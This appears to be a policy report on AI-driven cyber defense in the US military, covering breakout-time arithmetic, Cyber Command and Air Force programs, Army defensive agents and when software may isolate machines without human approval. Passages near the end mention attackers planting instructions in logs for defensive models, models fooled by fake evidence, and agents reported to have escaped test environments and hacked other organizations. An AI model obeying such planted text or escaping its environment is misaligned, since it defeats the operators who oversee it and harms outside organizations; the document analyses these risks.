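CrowdStrike's figures for criminal intruders in 2025 give two breakout times to test against, an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. The defenders' times in this table are invented:

| Who does what | Detect | Decide | Contain | Total | 29-minute breakout | 27-second breakout |
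|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 12 min | 15 min | 8 min | 35 min | Too late | Too late |
| Software detects and contains, an officer decides | 10 s | 15 min | 5 s | 15 min 15 s | In time | Too late |
| The same, with the officer already at the screen | 10 s | 1 min | 5 s | 1 min 15 s | In time | Too late |
| Software does everything | 10 s | 1 s | 5 s | 16 s | In time | In time |

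Automating detection and containment is enough to beat the average intruder. The officer's 15-minute decision then makes up 98 percent of the total time, and doubling the software's speed would save only seven and a half seconds. Against the 27-second intruder, the software's steps leave 12 seconds for the decision. A person can press a button in that time, but can't learn enough to judge whether to press it.

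A team that needs 15 minutes to respond loses to any intruder who breaks out in 14, even if the team is faster than the average breakout time. Some AI attacks are much slower. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, but that covers the whole attack, and the model must have first moved to another machine earlier.

The table also covers only one intrusion at a time. Suppose an officer needs three minutes for each decision and so can make 20 an hour. If many attacks together produce 60 requests in an hour, 40 are still waiting at the end of it, and the newest will wait another two hours. Human approval can therefore limit the speed of the defense even when no single attacker is fast.

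People can keep control and still respond fast enough to AI-enabled attacks if they decide in advance what software may do on its own. A commander might let software isolate any office laptop that shows certain signs of a break-in, but require a person's approval before it touches a server. In military terms, a person would be "on the loop" for laptops, watching and able to intervene, and "in the loop" for servers, approving each action.

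### Cyber Command's money

US Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" program in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) describes what the money is for. The 2027 request is less than 0.7 percent of the nearly $20.5 billion that the Pentagon planned for all cyberspace activities that year, according to MeriTalk.

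The budget documents say the command needs AI to respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". The defensive work they list is more modest: automated use of intelligence, faster analysis of malicious software and standardized reports. These help people understand an attack sooner but don't contain it. The same program funds choosing targets and planning offensive operations, reconnaissance, and "AI assurance", which means checking that the models are reliable. It would also give staff access to large language models at several levels of classification.

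The command expects to spend less later: $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. A drop would make sense if the early money paid for setup, and later costs may appear in other budgets. But models cost money to run, and an agent that watches a network has to run all the time.

A budget summary on HigherGov describes 90-day trials in which the command's national mission force tests AI for detecting threats and analyzing data. At the rate AISI measured, the length of hacking tasks that models can handle grows by about half in 90 days, so attackers may have improved noticeably by the time a trial ends.

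In September 2026 Cyber Command named Ronzelle Green, previously head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as its chief AI officer. Green replaced Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, who was the first person in the job and held it for less than a year. In *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, Matishak (2026) quotes an unnamed command official as saying that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". Other sources wanted Green to bring these separate AI projects together. Separate projects are a good way to find out what works, but they become a problem once agents start acting on shared networks. For instance, one unit's agent could mistake another's for an intruder, because agents, like intruders, search machines that ordinary users never touch.

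### Task Force Lexington

The most detailed public account of military defensive agents comes from the Army. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with eight to ten people and revealed it at a conference that August. The team built and trained its first agents in about 45 days. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that the command now has 17 "agentic mission elements", which search the Pentagon's network every day. Other agents simulate attackers in tests.

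Each agent has the same kind of job as a human specialist, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion), and a qualification record to match. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, the agent trains for its job, then goes on a mission while a person watches. When it makes a mistake, staff show it the right way and it retrains.

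Eubank said that his staff ask every day which risks a person should accept and which an agent could, but "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." In October he still said that all the work had a human in the loop, but he was considering letting agents do some of it alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes a governance board that decides whether an agent has done a routine task well enough to continue without supervision. Because such a board decides in advance, an agent it approves could act within seconds.

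Ceder also reports that every AI team checked in with its human team daily. That schedule suits the search for a spy who has been in the network for months, but it would be far too slow for an agent that isolates machines. Such an agent would need either constant supervision or permission to act alone.

Eubank has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of the cost of tokens. He said that without better AI governance "we're going to price ourselves out of business", and that the command would never have enough computing power. Avoiding these models saves money and makes the Army less dependent on the leading companies, but its agents may be weaker than those of an attacker who uses the best model available. The task force hasn't published a comparison that would show the difference.

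### What Air Forces Cyber has fielded

The command's clearest recent step toward faster defense doesn't depend on AI. On 8 July 2026 the 688th Cyberspace Wing, which runs the monitoring units, began using Comply-to-Connect, a Pentagon security system that checks whether a device meets certain standards before letting it onto the network. The wing's commander, Col. Chantal Booker, presents the work as a response to threats that AI is speeding up (16th Air Force, 2026). Operators checked computers against five standards. The system quarantined the computers that failed, and local communications squadrons had to repair them by hand.

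In August, the wing planned to add application whitelisting, which removes unapproved software and stops it from running. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this phase as using "artificial intelligence-automated software", while the official release calls it only "automated". Whitelisting doesn't need AI, since a program is either on the approved list or not. A fixed rule is very fast and would stop an intruder who brings unapproved tools, but it does little against a group like Volt Typhoon, which uses the administrators' own approved programs.

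Automatic quarantine can lock out legitimate users, as the Air Force recently found. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры опоздали. Сотни компьютеров Пентагона заблокировались сами, без чьей-либо «помощи»*, relays a Federal News Network report that thousands of Air Force computers had locked their users out over several weeks. The Russian headline says hundreds, and insiders thought the number could be in the tens of thousands, but the Air Force declined to give one. The system locked computers that had missed a security update, and the Air Force had begun issuing updates more often to keep ahead of attackers.

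Only some users were warned, and a few lost access even though they believed their machines were in order. People missed official trips, and classes stopped. Getting a computer back took from a few hours to several days, depending on how busy the local communications unit was. If 5,000 people each lost one working day, the Air Force lost about 20 years of work. No attacker was involved, and the software only had to apply a simple rule, which is much easier than deciding whether a login looks suspicious, as an AI agent would have to do.

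The command's plans for AI are less concrete. The 688th Cyberspace Wing has signed a charter for an initiative called MAAD (machine learning, artificial intelligence, automation and data analytics), which could bring AI agents into the centers that run and monitor its networks. The charter sets up a team that meets every two weeks to choose projects, but the announcement includes no finished tool. Guzman mentions work with industry and universities on AI and automation but names no product.

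The wider Air Force has bought more AI tools for cyber defense. *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026) lists a $40 million contract with World Wide Technology for an AI-enabled security operations center, and a $120 million order for General Dynamics Information Technology to provide an "AI-enabled" zero trust tool to 187 bases. Collins describes these products as on order and gives no results from their use. Collins also cites Col. John Picklesimer, then commander of the 67th Cyberspace Wing, who said in May 2025 that AI was already helping airmen cope with too much data by picking out significant threats for people to examine.

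According to public evidence, Air Forces Cyber uses AI to help sort data and relies on fixed rules to block devices. Nothing published shows it letting an AI agent isolate a machine during an attack.

### Claims and measurements

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up military work comes from the people in charge of it. Eubank said an agent did in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, but he didn't describe the task or say whether anyone had checked the agent's answers against the officer's. Pentagon leaders say the agents available to staff since December 2025 do weeks of work in hours. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) warns that "just moving faster won't be enough", because the same tools are changing the nature of the attacks.

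A better measurement comes from a laboratory test in which Ghifiardi's software cut off an attacker in 303 milliseconds, but the test relied on a trap that no legitimate user had reason to touch. On a real network, most of the difficulty is deciding which of thousands of ambiguous events are attacks.

Commanders would need three figures to judge a defensive agent: how long it takes to contain an intruder, what share of intrusions it misses, and how many legitimate machines it cuts off. The military has published none of these. The breach of Cloud One shows why such figures matter. Stone and Satter (2026) reported on 27 November, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, that the breach could put a great deal of tactical, personnel and logistics data at risk. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), the hackers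 did not affect any mission-critical or classified systems. The defenders may have contained them quickly, or the hackers may have taken what they wanted and had no interest in going further, but outsiders can't tell which without a detection time.

### When software should act alone

False alarms are the main practical argument for keeping a person in the loop. Suppose software has reduced the day's alerts to 2,500, of which five are real intrusions. An agent that catches 99 percent of the real intrusions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other alerts would isolate about five compromised machines and 25 uncompromised ones. About five out of six isolations would be mistakes, even though the agent judged 99 percent of the alerts correctly.

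Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine. Let p be the chance that an alert is a real intrusion, L the extra harm from waiting for a person, and M the harm from cutting off an innocent machine. Acting at once is better on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × M, or p > M / (L + M)

For an office laptop, M might be 1 and L 50, because an intruder could spread from it. Software should then isolate the laptop if the chance of a real intrusion is above about 2 percent. For a server that sends out orders during a war, M might be 200, which raises the threshold to 80 percent. The agent in the example is right about 17 percent of the time when it wants to isolate something, so it should act alone on the laptop and ask a person about the server. (The values are invented, and the hard part in practice would be agreeing on them before an attack.)

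An attacker can also exploit automatic responses. If software isolates any machine that shows certain signs, an intruder can fake those signs on a machine the mission needs, and the defenders' own software will take it offline. A model that reads logs and emails also reads text that attackers may have written, which could include instructions to ignore the attackers. In the decoy tests, capable models mistook fake evidence for real success hundreds of times, and there is no obvious reason a defensive model would be harder to fool.

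Agents can also go wrong without an attacker's help. DefenseScoop noted that Eubank spoke after several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. A defensive agent needs broad access, so one that goes wrong, or that an intruder takes over, could do more damage than most stolen accounts.

The case for automatic action is that in the fastest intrusions, waiting for a person to approve a response lets the attacker succeed. An officer with 40 requests in the queue may also start approving them without reading them, which is no safer than letting software decide and still as slow as human review. Executives on a panel about defense against drones, where the time to react can also be seconds, made a similar argument, noting that AI attackers may not operate under the same oversight. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports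 that one of them, Michael Hiatt of the company Epirus, expects people to begin in the loop and gradually move outside it as they come to trust the system. However, Epirus sells such systems, and mistakenly shooting at a drone carries different risks from mistakenly cutting off a logistics network.

Air Force officials disagree somewhat about where that trust should come from. Joe Chapa, the service's director of innovation, said that AI systems are becoming more powerful but harder to explain, so trust has to come from leadership, culture and risk management as well as technical transparency, MeriTalk reported. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the service's battle network programs, preferred to limit AI to narrow uses in which operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like. They can then check the AI's work, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with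 Limitations of AI*. His approach suits alert sorting and log searches, but in a 27-second breakout operators would have time to check the AI's work only afterward.

Airmen have also heard mixed messages from senior officials. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, wants AI adopted rapidly across cyber operations. Stassis (2026), in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*, reported that Vice President JD Vance told the graduates in May 2026 not to "submit" to AI. An airman could follow both messages by leaving the analysis to an agent and keeping the decision, but that arrangement fails against the fastest intruders. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents. Permissions may matter most in an emergency, because even an airman who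 fully trusts the software can't let it isolate a server without the authority to do so.

The Air Force could make automatic action safer by making it easier to undo, even without a better model. After the July lockouts, some people waited days for a technician. If staff could reconnect a wrongly isolated server within minutes, the harm from a mistake might fall from 200 to 5 in the example above, and the threshold for acting alone would drop from 80 percent to about 9 percent.
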